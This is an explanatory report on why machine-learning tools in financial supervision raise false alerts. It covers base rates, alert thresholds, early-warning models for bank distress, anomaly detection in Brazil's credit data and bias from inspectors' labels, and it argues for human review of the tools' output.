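# False alerts from machine-learning tools in financial supervision and the need for human review

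## Machine-learning tools in financial supervision and what counts as a false alert

Financial supervisors are public authorities, in many countries the central bank, that check whether banks, insurers, investment funds and other financial firms obey the rules and stay sound. Many now use machine learning to pick firms, loans, trades, payments and documents for closer attention. Machine-learning software learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Some of its picks are mistakes and others add nothing to what the supervisor already knows, so staff check the output before the authority acts on it. This check is called human review if the person doing it has the power to reject the output.

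Suptech is short for supervisory technology. *Making suptech work* (Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2025) credits the Monetary Authority of Singapore with coining the word in 2017. It attributes the usual definition to Broeders and Prenio, who in 2018 defined suptech as supervisory authorities' use of innovative technology to support supervision. *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion*, a brief from CGAP, a research partnership housed at the World Bank, also includes technology for an authority's other functions, such as staffing and cybersecurity. This report uses the narrower sense and mainly covers machine learning and generative AI, meaning systems that produce text. Gambacorta and colleagues report that 171 authorities in 107 countries had suptech in live use by 2024, up from 54 authorities two years earlier.

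### What supervisors do and where machine learning enters

*AI for Risk-Based Supervision* (Dohotaru, Prisacaru and colleagues, 2025) divides a supervisory authority's work into market entry, when it licenses a firm and approves its owners and managers; ongoing supervision; and exit, when it restructures or winds up a failing firm. Most of the daily work is ongoing supervision. The authority collects regular reports on matters such as capital and lending, assesses how much risk each firm runs, and sends inspectors to look more closely. If they find a problem, the authority can order changes or impose a penalty. Customers could in principle monitor their own banks, but Gambacorta and colleagues note that this would be too great a burden for each of them, and that each would have reason to leave the effort to others.

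No authority has the staff to examine everything, so the standard approach is risk-based supervision, in which an authority spends most of its staff time on the firms and activities it judges most dangerous. Machine learning mainly helps authorities decide where to look. *AI Projects in Financial Supervisory Authorities* (Bains, Conde and colleagues, 2025) describes software at the European Central Bank that reads the questionnaires that help the bank judge whether managers are fit for their posts, and flags issues in the answers. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reports that agencies are using AI to monitor exposures and communications in securities and derivatives markets. People still make the critical decisions, and Dohotaru and colleagues expect that to remain true even in the long term.

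### Three kinds of tool

An alert here means any output that marks a firm, loan, trade, payment or passage of text as needing attention. Tools generate alerts in different ways.

A classifier learns from past cases that people have already labelled, such as loans marked as correctly classified or misclassified. During training, the software adjusts its internal settings until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. It then scores each new case and raises an alert when the score passes a chosen threshold. This method is well suited to finding misclassified loans. Prenio (2024), in *Peering through the hype*, describes a machine-learning tool that searches for loans that small banks and other lenders have put in the wrong category given their expected losses. It checks a lender's entire portfolio much faster than staff could by hand. Prenio warns that such a tool can identify risks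 only on the basis of its training data, and that users who expect more will lose confidence in it.

An anomaly detector needs no labels. It learns what is normal, such as how a bank's balance sheet usually moves from day to day, and flags anything that differs by more than a set amount. Brazil's central bank monitors balance sheets daily and uses machine learning to identify anomalies that could point to cyberattacks, money laundering or fraud, according to Starling Insights' *RegTech and SupTech in Central Banks* (2026). Because the detector measures only how unusual something is, somebody has to use other information to decide whether it is also a problem.

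Language tools read or write text. In *Supervisory screening with large language models*, Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil (2026) used a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to compare bank capital rules with the prospectuses of Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds from ten large European banks. These bonds are designed to absorb losses when a bank gets into trouble, so wording that departs from the rules can matter a great deal. The procedure yielded 79 recurrent differences for experts to consider. When a language tool writes text, such as a summary of a file for an inspector, a sentence that reports a problem serves as an alert and can be false in the same way.

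### The four outcomes

Suppose a tool examines 1,000 loans, 50 of which are actually misclassified, and raises 80 alerts. Each loan falls into one of four cells in a table called a confusion matrix.

| | Loan is misclassified | Loan is correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | Correct alert (true positive): 40 | False alert (false positive): 40 |
| **No alert** | Missed case (false negative): 10 | Correctly passed over (true negative): 910 |

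A false alert is thus an alert on a case that does not have the problem the tool looks for, and a missed case is one that has the problem and gets no alert. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct:

precision = correct alerts ÷ all alerts = 40 ÷ (40 + 40) = 50%

Recall is the share of real problems that receive an alert:

recall = correct alerts ÷ all real problems = 40 ÷ (40 + 10) = 80%

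An inspector working through the queue notices the tool's precision, because every second file turns out to be a false alert. The queue doesn't show recall, since the ten missed loans never appear in it. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to precision or recall. The tool is right about 950 loans in 1,000, mostly because so few had anything wrong with them.

Perez-Cruz and colleagues ran their model five times on each pairing of rules and prospectus and counted how often each finding came back. Of 193 distinct candidates, 45 appeared in all five runs, 34 in four, 27 in three, 31 in two and 56 in only one. They kept the 79 that appeared at least four times. Requiring all five appearances would have left 45 findings, and requiring only three would have left 106. A stricter threshold can never raise recall and may lower it. It should raise precision, but the counts can't confirm this because a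 model can repeat the same mistake in all five runs.

An uninformative alert is correct but concerns something already known, trivial or outside what the supervisor can act on. The table has no cell for such alerts, so they count as correct and raise the precision. If the inspectors already knew about 25 of the 40 misclassified loans, precision would still be 50%, but they would have learned something from only 15 of the 80 alerts. Whether an alert is uninformative also depends on who reads it. An inspector who has followed a bank for ten years may already know something that would be news to a successor. An alert about a known problem also has some value to someone testing the tool, as evidence that it can find problems of that type.

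### Cases that strain the definitions

These definitions depend on "the problem" being well specified and on someone eventually finding out whether it existed. For example, suppose a tool flags a bank as fragile, the supervisor investigates and presses management to raise capital, and two years later the bank is healthy. The alert counts as false if the tool was meant to predict failure, but it was correct and served its purpose if the tool was meant to detect fragility at the time.

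Something similar happened in Brazil. Using central bank data, Degryse and colleagues (2025) found that after what they call a suptech event, banks disclosed inconsistencies in their risk reporting and tightened credit to less creditworthy firms, which reduced the banks' risk. They favour moral suasion as the explanation, with banks learning more about what the regulator expected and could detect. A test that only compares alerts with later failures will therefore count an alert as false when supervision prevented the failure. It helps to define the problem in advance as a condition at the date of the alert, and to record what the supervisor did next. Even then, nobody can observe what would have happened to the bank if the supervisor had not acted.

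Unusual but lawful trades raise a different difficulty. Suppose a pension fund sells a large block of shares an hour before bad news breaks because its own rules require it to rebalance on that date. An anomaly detector that flags the sale makes no statistical error, since the sale was unusual. But the supervisor was looking for insider dealing, and there was none, so it makes more sense to call the alert false. If alerts were judged only by whether the trade was unusual, an anomaly detector could hardly ever raise a false one, because it flags only trades that are unusual by its own measure.

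Whether an alert about a legal text counts as false can depend on how the tool's purpose is worded. Perez-Cruz and colleagues stress that a flagged difference does not establish a breach, and that most prospectuses merely add detail or use discretion the rules allow. In a retrospective test on anonymised documents, they tried their procedure on Yes Bank in India, whose 2013 bonds required shareholders to bear losses before bondholders did. The model flagged this clause as contradicting the Indian rules in force in 2020, but the clause had complied when the bonds were issued, before the Reserve Bank of India changed the rules in 2015. The flag would be false if it were meant to report a breach at issue, but it was correct as a warning that these bonds would not absorb losses in the order the 2020 rules allowed. This difference had consequences in the bank's rescue of March 2020, when the bonds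 of 2016 and 2017, worth 84.15 billion rupees (about $1.1 billion), lost their entire value, while the 2013 bond escaped the write-off.

An alert that nobody investigates is unresolved, neither correct nor false, and the way an authority counts such alerts can considerably change how good a tool appears. Suppose staff investigate 50 of the 80 loan alerts above and confirm 35, so that precision among the checked alerts is 70%. Precision across all 80 would be 44% if the other 30 were all false and 81% if they were all correct. The 70% figure is a reasonable estimate for all 80 only if staff chose the 50 at random. If they opened the most promising alerts first, a smaller share of the rest will be correct. If only 5 of the remaining 30 are correct, for example, overall precision is 50%.

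### When the truth comes late, or is a judgment

Bains and colleagues suggest testing whether a tool makes supervision more effective by comparing its output with the outcome of inspections. But if inspectors visit only the firms the tool flags, the authority cannot learn what was wrong at the others. It can estimate the tool's precision from these visits, but to estimate recall it would also have to inspect some firms that received no alert.

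Inspections produce a finding within months, but other answers take years. The second bank in the retrospective test by Perez-Cruz and colleagues was Credit Suisse. Swiss rules required the terms of its AT1 bonds to permit a full write-off or conversion before the bank received public support. The prospectus added the condition that the support had to improve the bank's capital adequacy, and the model flagged this addition in all five runs. In March 2023 the bank received extraordinary liquidity assistance, and FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, ordered the write-down of bonds with a nominal value of about 16.5 billion francs. Bondholders disputed that the assistance met the contract's condition, and their legal challenge was still under way in August 2026. The two texts clearly differ, but more than three years after the write-down, the legal effect of that difference was still too unsettled to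 record as a label in a database.

In some areas of supervision, no later event can show whether an alert was correct. The right category for a loan depends on its expected losses, which two competent examiners may estimate differently. Whether a candidate is fit to run a bank is also a supervisor's judgement. A classifier trained on these judgements learns to predict what past inspectors concluded, and it learns to miss what they habitually overlooked. When the tool and the inspector disagree, the authority normally records the inspector's view as correct, so a sound alert that an inspector wrongly dismissed is counted as false. If the authority later retrains the tool on those records, the tool learns not to raise such alerts.

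### Supervisors' alerts and banks' own alerts

Banks also run their own alert systems, which search customers' payments for signs of money laundering. The Financial Stability Board's *The Use of Supervisory and Regulatory Technology by Authorities and Regulated Institutions* (2020) uses "suptech" for the authorities' tools and "regtech" for those that regulated firms use to meet their obligations. NVB, the Dutch Banking Association, says that rule-based monitoring often produces many false positives, by which it means alerts "that can be reasonably explained", the same test as for the pension fund's trade.

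Alerts at banks and supervisors have little else in common. A bank's alert goes to its compliance staff, uses the bank's data about its own customers, and ends with a closed file, a question to the customer or a report to the authorities. A supervisor's alert goes to a public official, may combine data from many firms, and can lead to an inspection of the bank itself. Prenio describes a supervisory tool that analyses suspicious transaction reports to find clusters of people and companies, together with the financial institutions involved, so a bank's mistaken report can contribute to a supervisor's alert. But because the users, data and targets differ, the false-alert rate in a bank's payment monitoring is not an estimate of the rate in a supervisor's tool.

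### What a wrong alert can cost

Every false alert takes staff time that, under risk-based supervision, would have gone to another firm. If reviewers miss the error, the authority may inspect a firm without good reason, and news of the inspection can damage the firm's reputation with customers and investors. CGAP warns that an authority that acts on opaque AI output can face legal challenges, and that it may lose public confidence if its decisions seem inconsistent or biased.

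False alerts can also harm people who never deal with the supervisor. CGAP points out that Brazilian banks tightened credit after the central bank's tools exposed inconsistencies in their reporting, and that the borrowers they turned away did worse economically. The supervisor had not required any change in risk-taking. Those inconsistencies were real, but a false alert could plausibly lead banks to pull back from risky borrowers in the same way, without justification.

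False alerts also reduce supervisors' trust in a tool. Prenio observes that supervisors who lack confidence in a tool may refuse to use it, especially when it is meant to identify supervisory problems, which can seem like a challenge to their judgment or competence. If they do, they also miss its correct alerts.

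## Why an accurate tool can still produce mostly false alerts

The share of alerts that are correct depends on how rare the problem is, as well as on how well the tool tells troubled firms from sound ones. Serious problems are usually rare among supervised firms, so even a good tool can raise far more false alerts than correct ones. Supervisors who open one file after another and find nothing wrong could therefore be mistaken if they conclude that their tool does not work.

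### How a low base rate produces false alerts

Precision depends on recall and on two further quantities. The base rate is the share of all examined firms that really have the problem. The false-positive rate is the share of sound firms that the tool wrongly flags, which is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are false. Multiplying the base rate by recall gives the proportion of all firms that receive a correct alert. Multiplying the proportion of sound firms by the false-positive rate gives the proportion that receive a false one. Therefore:

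precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

An authority might supervise 2,000 firms, 20 of which have a serious problem. If its tool has a recall of 80% and wrongly flags 5% of sound firms, it raises 16 correct alerts (80% of 20) and 99 false ones (5% of 1,980). Only 16 of the 115 alerts are correct, so precision is about 14%.

Overall accuracy is as poor a guide here as it was for the loans. This tool classifies about 95% of the firms correctly, but a useless tool that never raised an alert would classify about 99% correctly.

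The alerts are still informative. Before the tool runs, a firm picked at random has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious problem. After it runs, the chance is about 1 in 7 for a flagged firm and about 1 in 470 for a firm without an alert. In terms of odds, a firm starts at 1 to 99, and an alert multiplies this by recall divided by the false-positive rate, here 80% ÷ 5% = 16, which gives 16 to 99. Better software can increase the factor of 16 but can't change the starting odds, which depend on how common serious problems are among the firms.

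If 400 of the 2,000 firms had a serious problem, the same tool would raise 320 correct alerts and 80 false ones, for a precision of 80%. The loan tool in the earlier example also had a recall of 80%, and it wrongly flagged about 4% of correctly classified loans. Half its alerts were correct, a larger share than when only one firm in 100 has a problem, mainly because one loan in 20 was misclassified. An authority therefore cannot assume that a tool will be as precise on one group of firms as it was on another. A tool tested on banks in the middle of a crisis, or on files that staff chose because they contained problems, will look more precise than it will be in routine use.

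The tool would have to be much better to reach 50% precision at the original base rate. If its recall stayed at 80%, it could wrongly flag at most 16 of the 1,980 sound firms, a false-positive rate of about 0.8%.

### What a stricter threshold gains and loses

The authority can cut false alerts without a better tool by raising the score required for an alert. For example, a stricter threshold might lower the false-positive rate to 1% and recall to 60%.

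| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 1% |
| Correct alerts | 16 | 12 |
| False alerts | 99 | about 20 |
| Missed problems | 4 | 8 |
| Precision | 14% | 38% |

The strict setting shrinks the queue from 115 files to 32, and more than a third of those 32 contain a real problem. Staff will probably be pleased, but the number of missed problems, which don't appear in the queue, has doubled. The strict setting drops about 83 alerts, and 4 of them were correct. To choose between the settings, the authority has to decide whether finding those 4 problems is worth about 83 more reviews, which it can't do just by comparing 14% with 38%.

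Authorities have run into this difficulty in practice. In *Suptech tools for prudential supervision and their use during the pandemic*, Beerman, Prenio and Zamil (2021) reviewed 71 tools in 20 jurisdictions. The obstacles they list to wider adoption include calibrating the tools' settings, poor data and supervisors' limited data science skills. They warn that a setting that is too tight may cause a tool to miss supervisory issues, while a very loose one can flag too many irrelevant issues.

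An "irrelevant" alert could be either false or uninformative, and a threshold mainly helps with the false ones. A bank whose weak capital supervisors already know about may well get one of the highest scores, so a stricter threshold would keep that alert and drop a less certain one about a bank nobody had been watching. To remove uninformative alerts, the authority would have to give the tool a record of what its supervisors already know.

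### When a high share of false alerts is the right policy

The general principle for choosing between two kinds of error is to estimate how likely each possible answer is to be true, then make the prediction with the lowest expected cost (Elkan 2001, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*). For a supervisor, these errors are a needless review, which costs C1, and a missed problem, which costs C2.

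Let p be the probability that a particular firm has a serious problem. If the tool flags the firm, the review is needless with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. If the tool does not flag it, the authority misses a problem with probability p, at an expected cost of p × C2. Flagging is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2

which rearranges to

p > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2)

C2 is the loss from missing a problem, minus the cost of reviewing the firm. The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise the problem when they check an alert. If they overlook some problems, each alert is worth less and the threshold should be higher.

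If a missed problem costs 20 times as much as a needless review, the authority should review any firm whose chance of having a problem is above 1 ÷ 21, or about 4.8%. Among firms just above this threshold, about 20 reviews in 21 will find nothing. Precision over all alerts will be higher, because other firms score well above the threshold, but it can easily stay below one half.

The rule gives a threshold of 50% only when the two errors are equally serious. Many tools use 50% anyway because it is the usual software default. An authority that never changes it treats overlooking a failing bank as no worse than opening a file unnecessarily. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of the documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, warns that this default is most likely not the best choice for the task at hand.

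Which setting is better for the 2,000 firms depends on how much harm a missed problem does compared with a needless review. If a missed problem does as much harm as 20 needless reviews, the two settings are almost equal, with a total harm of 99 + 4 × 20 = 179 for the loose setting and about 20 + 8 × 20 = 180 for the strict one. If it does as much harm as 10, the strict setting is clearly better, at 100 against 139. If it does as much harm as 50, the loose setting is better, at 299 against 420. The loose setting is therefore better once a missed problem does more harm than about 20 needless reviews, even though six out of seven of its alerts are false.

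### Objections to the cost rule

Few authorities could say what C2 is. The consequences of a missed problem range from a late correction to the collapse of a bank, and much depends on whether the supervisor could have prevented the damage. Balan and Zamil (2026), in *Acting under uncertainty*, find that supervisors work with an implicit tolerance for missed or badly handled risks, which different teams may apply inconsistently. Very few authorities have written theirs down. The paper examines two that have, Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) and the European Central Bank's supervisory arm, and both rely mainly on qualitative statements instead of numerical limits.

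The harm from a missed problem also differs from firm to firm. Balan and Zamil report that OSFI may accept missed risks at a less important institution but has a very low tolerance for failures that could affect the whole financial system. The cost rule therefore needs a different C2 for each group of firms. If a missed problem is as bad as 5 needless reviews at a small lender and 100 at a very large bank, the thresholds are about 17% for small lenders and 1% for large banks. A single threshold for every firm would be too low for the small lenders, too high for the large banks, or both.

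The rule is still useful because it also works in reverse. Every threshold implies how many needless reviews are as bad as one missed problem, even if nobody has calculated the number. An authority that sets its threshold at 10% is acting as if the number were 9. Senior supervisors may be unable to put a figure on the harm from a missed problem but quite able to say that 9 is far too low.

Limited staff time is a more practical objection. If the authority can carry out only 60 reviews and staff choose at random from the loose setting's 115 alerts, they will find about 8 of the 20 problems. The strict setting would have given them 32 files containing 12 problems. They do better still by keeping the loose setting and starting with the highest scores, because the top 32 files contain the same 12 problems and the next 28 probably contain one or two more. To do this, reviewers need to see the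 scores, or at least the ranking, rather than just a yes or no. If they run out of time before reaching the cost-based threshold, the authority can use the firms left unreviewed to estimate roughly what more staff would be worth.

Capacity also depends on how supervisors spend their time. Balan and Zamil say supervisors tend to aim for exhaustive coverage, and that professional habit and the fear of missing something reinforce this. The ECB uses dashboards to monitor how its teams set priorities and challenges teams that take on too much. A loose alert threshold could strengthen the tendency towards exhaustive coverage if staff feel obliged to investigate every alert at the same depth.

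The rule also requires probabilities, and a tool's scores may not be probabilities. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about one in ten of the firms that score 10% have the problem. An anomaly detector's score measures distance from normal behaviour, and the count of repeated findings that Perez-Cruz and colleagues used to screen bond prospectuses measures how consistently the model produces the same answer. Neither is the probability of a problem. Even a classifier's percentages can be wrong. If every score were twice the true probability, a threshold of 4.8% would send firms with only a 2.4% chance of a problem to review, as if a missed problem were as bad as about 40 needless reviews instead of 20.

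An authority can check calibration by comparing scores with outcomes on cases it kept out of the training data. It can also try a range of thresholds on those cases and keep the one with the lowest total cost, which doesn't require probabilities. Both methods need a reasonable number of real problems among those cases, so an authority that finds 20 a year will have only a rough idea of its best threshold.

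### Early-warning models for bank distress

Early-warning models estimate which banks are likely to get into difficulty, so that supervisors can step in before they fail. Researchers at central banks and regulators have published data and error rates for several of these models. The models have few failures to learn from. Suss and Treitel (2019), in *Predicting bank distress in the UK with machine learning*, found only 21 British cases since 2001, even counting bailouts and distressed mergers. Like others in the field, they predicted distress, which is broader than failure. This gives a model more examples to learn from, but it also raises the base rate, which makes precision look better than it would for outright failure.

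Suss and Treitel, who worked at the Bank of England, compared six methods of predicting bank distress a year ahead from 31 financial and economic indicators. They counted a bank as distressed if supervisors had placed it in the top three of ten risk grades. Their quarterly data covered 170 banks and building societies from 2006 to 2012. The best method was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the bank that the software derives from a random part of the data, and the score is the share of trees that vote for distress.

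Suss and Treitel tested each model only on banks and quarters that were both absent from its training data. Observations of the same bank in neighbouring quarters are similar, so a model could otherwise do well simply by recognising banks from its training data. They repeated the whole exercise ten times.

At a threshold of 50%, the random forest missed 16.7% of distressed cases and wrongly flagged 33.6% of sound ones. At 25%, it missed only 2.2% but wrongly flagged 73.0%. Because the period included the financial crisis, 56.7% of observations were in distress, so these rates imply a precision of about 76% at the 50% threshold and 64% at the 25% threshold. With the same error rates, the 2,000 firms in the example above would produce about 17 correct alerts and 665 false ones at the 50% threshold, a precision of around 2%. A model trained in calmer times would have different error rates, so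 these figures are not a forecast, but they show how much the crisis years raised the model's precision.

The study also provides evidence on whether scores can serve as probabilities. Suss and Treitel sorted the predictions into bands of five percentage points and compared each band with the share of banks that were actually distressed. The random forest's scores matched those shares well, unlike the scores from two other methods. The published error rates also imply that roughly a third of the cases that scored between the two thresholds were distressed, which is within the 25% to 50% expected if the scores are sound.

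Suss and Treitel then varied the cost of a missed case from 1 to 50 times that of a false alarm. With equal costs, the random forest was barely better than logistic regression, the traditional statistical method, but its advantage grew as the relative cost of a missed case rose. At the 25% threshold, it missed fewer distressed banks than logistic regression but wrongly flagged more sound ones (73.0% against 55.5%). The choice of method, like the choice of threshold, therefore depends on the relative costs of missed cases and false alarms.

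*A new approach to Early Warning Systems for small European banks* (Bräuning, Malikkidou and colleagues, 2019) describes a model for the roughly 3,000 smaller banks that national authorities supervise together with the ECB. Its training treated a missed case as twice as serious as a false alarm, which implies a threshold of one third under the cost rule. The model is a single decision tree with 12 indicators. It checks profitability first and then, for profitable banks, bad loans. Supervisors can follow each classification through the tree, which is an advantage over a random forest.

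On a randomly held-out quarter of the data, the tree missed about 10% of distress cases and wrongly flagged about 3% of sound banks. A logistic regression wrongly flagged 2% but missed 19%. The share of the tree's alerts that are correct depends heavily on how common distress is. The reported statistics are consistent with a test sample in which about a tenth of observations were distressed, and in such a sample about three quarters of alerts would be correct. But the 350 or so distress cases came from six quarters and some 3,000 banks, which suggests that the distress rate across the whole sector is nearer 2%. At that rate, a tree with the same error rates would be correct in about 38% of its alerts.

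When Bräuning and colleagues checked the model against events in 2017, it had identified 79% of distress cases, down from 90% in the earlier test. They attribute the missed cases mainly to problems such as poor governance, which the model's data did not capture. The earlier test may also have overstated the model's accuracy, because its sample was drawn at random and a bank that stayed in distress for several quarters could appear in both the training and the test data. Supervisors already used the tool widely for small banks, but only to help decide which ones to follow more closely. Bräuning and colleagues insist that it should not trigger supervisory action, directly or indirectly.

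A more recent model from the European Banking Authority, an EU agency, covers large banks. Malikkidou and Strohbach (2025), in *Predicting bank distress in Europe*, define distress as coming close to the regulatory requirements for capital, leverage or liquidity, and predict it at least a year ahead. Their random forest at first missed most distressed banks, because these made up a small part of the training data. They therefore removed sound cases at random, a method called undersampling, to give distressed ones more weight. They tested the model on observations from the same years as the training data, and then on a later period, from mid-2022 to September 2023. The following counts are reconstructed from the rates in the paper. Each case is one bank in one quarter.

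| Random forest | Distressed cases | Correct alerts | False alerts | Missed cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No undersampling, same period | 67 of 380 | 27 | 8 | 40 | 77% |
| Undersampling, same period | 67 of 380 | 59 | 63 | 8 | 48% |
| Undersampling, later period | 14 of 430 | 12 | 46 | 2 | 21% |

Undersampling found 32 more distressed cases but produced 55 more false alerts, which is worthwhile if a missed case does at least twice as much harm as a needless review. In the later period, recall was almost unchanged, and the false-positive rate, the share of sound banks wrongly flagged, fell from 20% to 11%. Precision still fell from 48% to 21%, meaning that about four in five alerts were false, because the base rate of distress had fallen from about 18% to 3%. The later recall of 86% rests on only 14 cases, and one more miss would have reduced it to 79%.

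Undersampling has much the same effect as moving the threshold. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* cites experiments by Maloof in 2003 in which changing the balance of the training data gave virtually the same results as adjusting the threshold. If undersampling makes the two groups equal in size, a score of 50% corresponds to a true probability of about 18% in the original data, and the cost rule then implies that a missed case is nearly five times as bad as a needless review. Undersampling also distorts the scores. Malikkidou and Strohbach report that the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, rose from 0.080 to 0.143. A supervisor who saw a score of 70% from such a model could easily think the bank was in serious trouble, when the true probability might be about one in three.

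Malikkidou and Strohbach deliberately accept the extra false alarms. They recognise that false alarms could damage a supervisor's credibility, but consider the risk limited because a signal only prompts a deeper analysis of the bank, in which the supervisor can find out that the signal was false. In the later period, this would have meant about nine needless analyses a quarter among some 86 banks.

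## How tools that analyse figures and transactions go wrong

A low base rate explains why an authority should expect many false alerts, but not why a tool flags a particular sound loan or bank. The causes of individual false alerts include errors in the reported data, unusual but lawful behaviour, incomplete labels, changed conditions, and types of problem that were not in the training data. Much of the evidence comes from Brazil, where researchers have described several of the central bank's tools in unusual detail.

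### How an anomaly detector scores a case

The Central Bank of Brazil's credit registry receives data on 1.1 billion credit operations every month. *Leveraging Machine Learning to Enhance Credit Data Quality* (Masunda, Peixoto and Pereira, 2025) describes a pilot that searched the registry for misreported payroll loans, which borrowers repay through deductions from their wages. The software examined four fields: the interest rate, the amount paid out, the borrower's monthly income and the length of the loan in days. It had no labelled examples of errors to learn from.

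The pilot used an isolation forest, a method that measures how easily random cuts separate one case from all the others. It works as follows:

1. The software draws a random tenth of the training loans, here about 5.5 million out of 55 million.
2. It picks one of the four fields at random, picks a random value between the lowest and highest in that field, and divides the loans into those above and those below.
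3. It keeps dividing each group in the same way until the loans stand alone. The cuts form a tree, and the number of cuts needed to isolate a loan is the loan's path length.
4. It builds 100 such trees and averages each loan's path length across them. The shorter the average path, the higher the score.
5. It flags every loan whose score passes a threshold.

The flagged loans included three with reported interest rates of 9,999%, 6,364% and 4,315%. If these were the highest rates in one tree's sample and the lowest was zero, a first cut on the interest rate would have a 36% chance of falling between the top two and isolating the 9,999% loan at once. A loan at an ordinary rate has millions of near neighbours, so isolating it takes many more cuts.

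The usual formula turns path length into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 2^(−average path length ÷ typical path length)

The typical path length depends only on the size of the sample, and for 5.5 million loans it is about 30 cuts. A loan that takes 30 cuts to isolate scores 0.5, and one that takes 10 scores about 0.79. The score shows only how easy a loan is to isolate, although Masunda and colleagues describe it as the likelihood that the loan is anomalous.

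An autoencoder, a type of neural network that can also detect anomalies, compresses each case into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. The score is the size of the rebuilding error, which tends to be small for common cases and large for rare ones. This score, too, does not measure whether a figure is correct.

### Why rare does not mean wrong

The pilot flagged 278 loans at nine lenders, and the central bank asked the lenders to check them. Eight lenders replied, covering 206 loans. They confirmed an error in 179 and reported that the other 27 were accurate, which gives a precision of 87%. The remaining 72 loans are unresolved, so precision across all 278 could be between 64% and 90%.

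Most of the 27 false alerts concerned borrowers who earned more than 30,000 reais a month (about $5,260) or loans of more than 500,000 reais. Such loans differ greatly from most payroll loans, so random cuts isolate them quickly even when every figure is correct.

The central bank responded by training one model on high earners and another on everyone else, so that the software would compare a high earner's loan with loans to similar people. Precision rose to 97%. This probably overstates the new models' precision, because the central bank calculated it on loans that lenders had already checked, including the false alerts that had prompted the change. If the new models still flagged all 179 confirmed errors, they produced five or six false alerts on these loans, down from 27. But they may also flag loans that the old model did not, and nobody had yet checked those.

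The pilot measured only precision, so its results don't show how many errors it missed. An isolation forest is especially likely to miss common errors. If a lender's system put monthly interest rates in a field meant for annual ones, hundreds of thousands of its loans could carry the same kind of wrong figure. These loans would lie close together, take as many cuts to separate as correct ones, and receive ordinary scores, whereas a single typing error would stand out far more.

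The answers also came from the lenders. Confirming a figure is easier than tracing a loan through old records and correcting it, so a lender may report a real error as a false alert. Lenders replied in free text, which the registry's staff found hard to analyse. Masunda and colleagues want lenders to explain what made a correctly reported loan stand out from the rest of the market, which would help the central bank refine its models.

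### Reporting errors that look like risk

One flagged loan was for 957,425 reais to a borrower who earned 6,300 a month. An extra digit could explain the amount, but so could reckless lending or fraud. If the cause was an extra digit, the alert would be correct from a tool designed to detect reporting errors but false from one designed to detect risky lending.

Reporting errors can also hide risk. Two of the flagged loans showed monthly incomes of about two trillion reais. Both numbers begin with 20020911, which looks like a date, and the remaining digits would make plausible incomes of 1,342.95 and 5,455.94 reais, so a system had probably joined a date to an income. A credit-risk model that used the reported figures would rate these borrowers as extremely safe.

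Central banks therefore try to catch errors before other tools use the data. *Quality checks on granular banking data* (Zambuto, Buzzi and colleagues, 2020) describes a Bank of Italy test of machine learning on the figures that banks report about payment services. An earlier paper by Zambuto with the same title explains why the usual checks are weak for these data. They work best when figures have a fixed relationship, such as a total that must equal the sum of its parts, but payment data contain few strong relationships of this kind.

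The method, called a quantile regression forest, predicts a range of plausible values instead of a single value. Decision trees trained on earlier periods sort past reports into groups with similar characteristics. When a new figure arrives, the software finds the groups its report belongs to and uses the spread of past values in those groups to calculate a range that should contain, say, 99% of correct values. It flags any figure outside that range.

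A tool that flags figures outside the range expected to contain 99% of correct figures will inevitably raise some false alerts, even if the range is accurate. If banks report 100,000 correct figures, the tool will flag about 1,000 of them.

Bank of Italy staff tested the method by asking the reporting institutions about the figures it flagged. Zambuto and colleagues report that it had high precision and found outliers that the standard procedures had missed. This is good evidence that the method is a useful addition to the older checks. But as in Brazil, the test covered only flagged figures, so it couldn't measure recall.

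Comparing one set of reports with another can also reduce false alerts. Maddaloni, Continanza and colleagues did this with AnaCredit, the euro area's database of individual loans, in *Stacking Machine-Learning Models for Anomaly Detection*. Their models use patterns in other bank data on similar activities, recorded at a different level of detail, to find possible outliers for banks to check. If a bank's lending doubles in one dataset, a similar rise in another suggests that the bank did lend more. The comparison is less useful if the bank fills both datasets from the same faulty system, because the wrong figures will match.

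### Labels that record what inspectors chose to examine

Classifiers depend on their labels as well as on the reported figures. In *Artificial Intelligence for Financial Sector Supervision*, Boeddu, Feyen and colleagues (2025) describe ADAM, a Central Bank of Brazil tool that looks for loans and other credit exposures on which a lender has recognised too little expected loss. Such a lender looks healthier than it is. ADAM can analyse up to three million exposures, and supervisors then consider the results. The central bank supervises nearly 1,900 entities and finds tools like this particularly valuable for lower-risk ones, which may not be a priority for inspection. Past inspections are also likely to provide the fewest labels for these lenders.

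Boeddu and colleagues give no error rate for ADAM, but even a low one would matter. If it wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 sound exposures, it would raise nearly 3,000 false alerts across three million exposures.

Error figures exist for an experiment on a similar problem, in which Antunes (2021) trained two random forests to identify bad borrowers from 26 indicators of their past credit behaviour. The first was trained on the grades that central bank inspectors gave 6,581 borrowers in 12 on-site examinations between 2015 and 2018, and the second on banks' own ratings of about a million borrowers. Antunes then applied both models to 1,338 borrowers of a medium-sized bank, 59 of whom inspectors had judged bad.

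| Source of labels | Correct alerts | False alerts | Missed cases | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' findings | 39 | 31 | 20 | 56% | 66% |
| Banks' own ratings | 17 | 6 | 42 | 74% | 29% |

The model trained on banks' ratings had better precision but missed more than twice as many bad borrowers. One likely reason is evergreening, in which a bank repeatedly renews a loan so that it never becomes 90 days overdue. The bank may also give the borrower a good rating, and a model trained on that rating learns to treat such loans as sound. Antunes considers missed cases much more serious than false alerts, because inspectors can discard a false alert during the examination but do not review borrowers the model rates as good.

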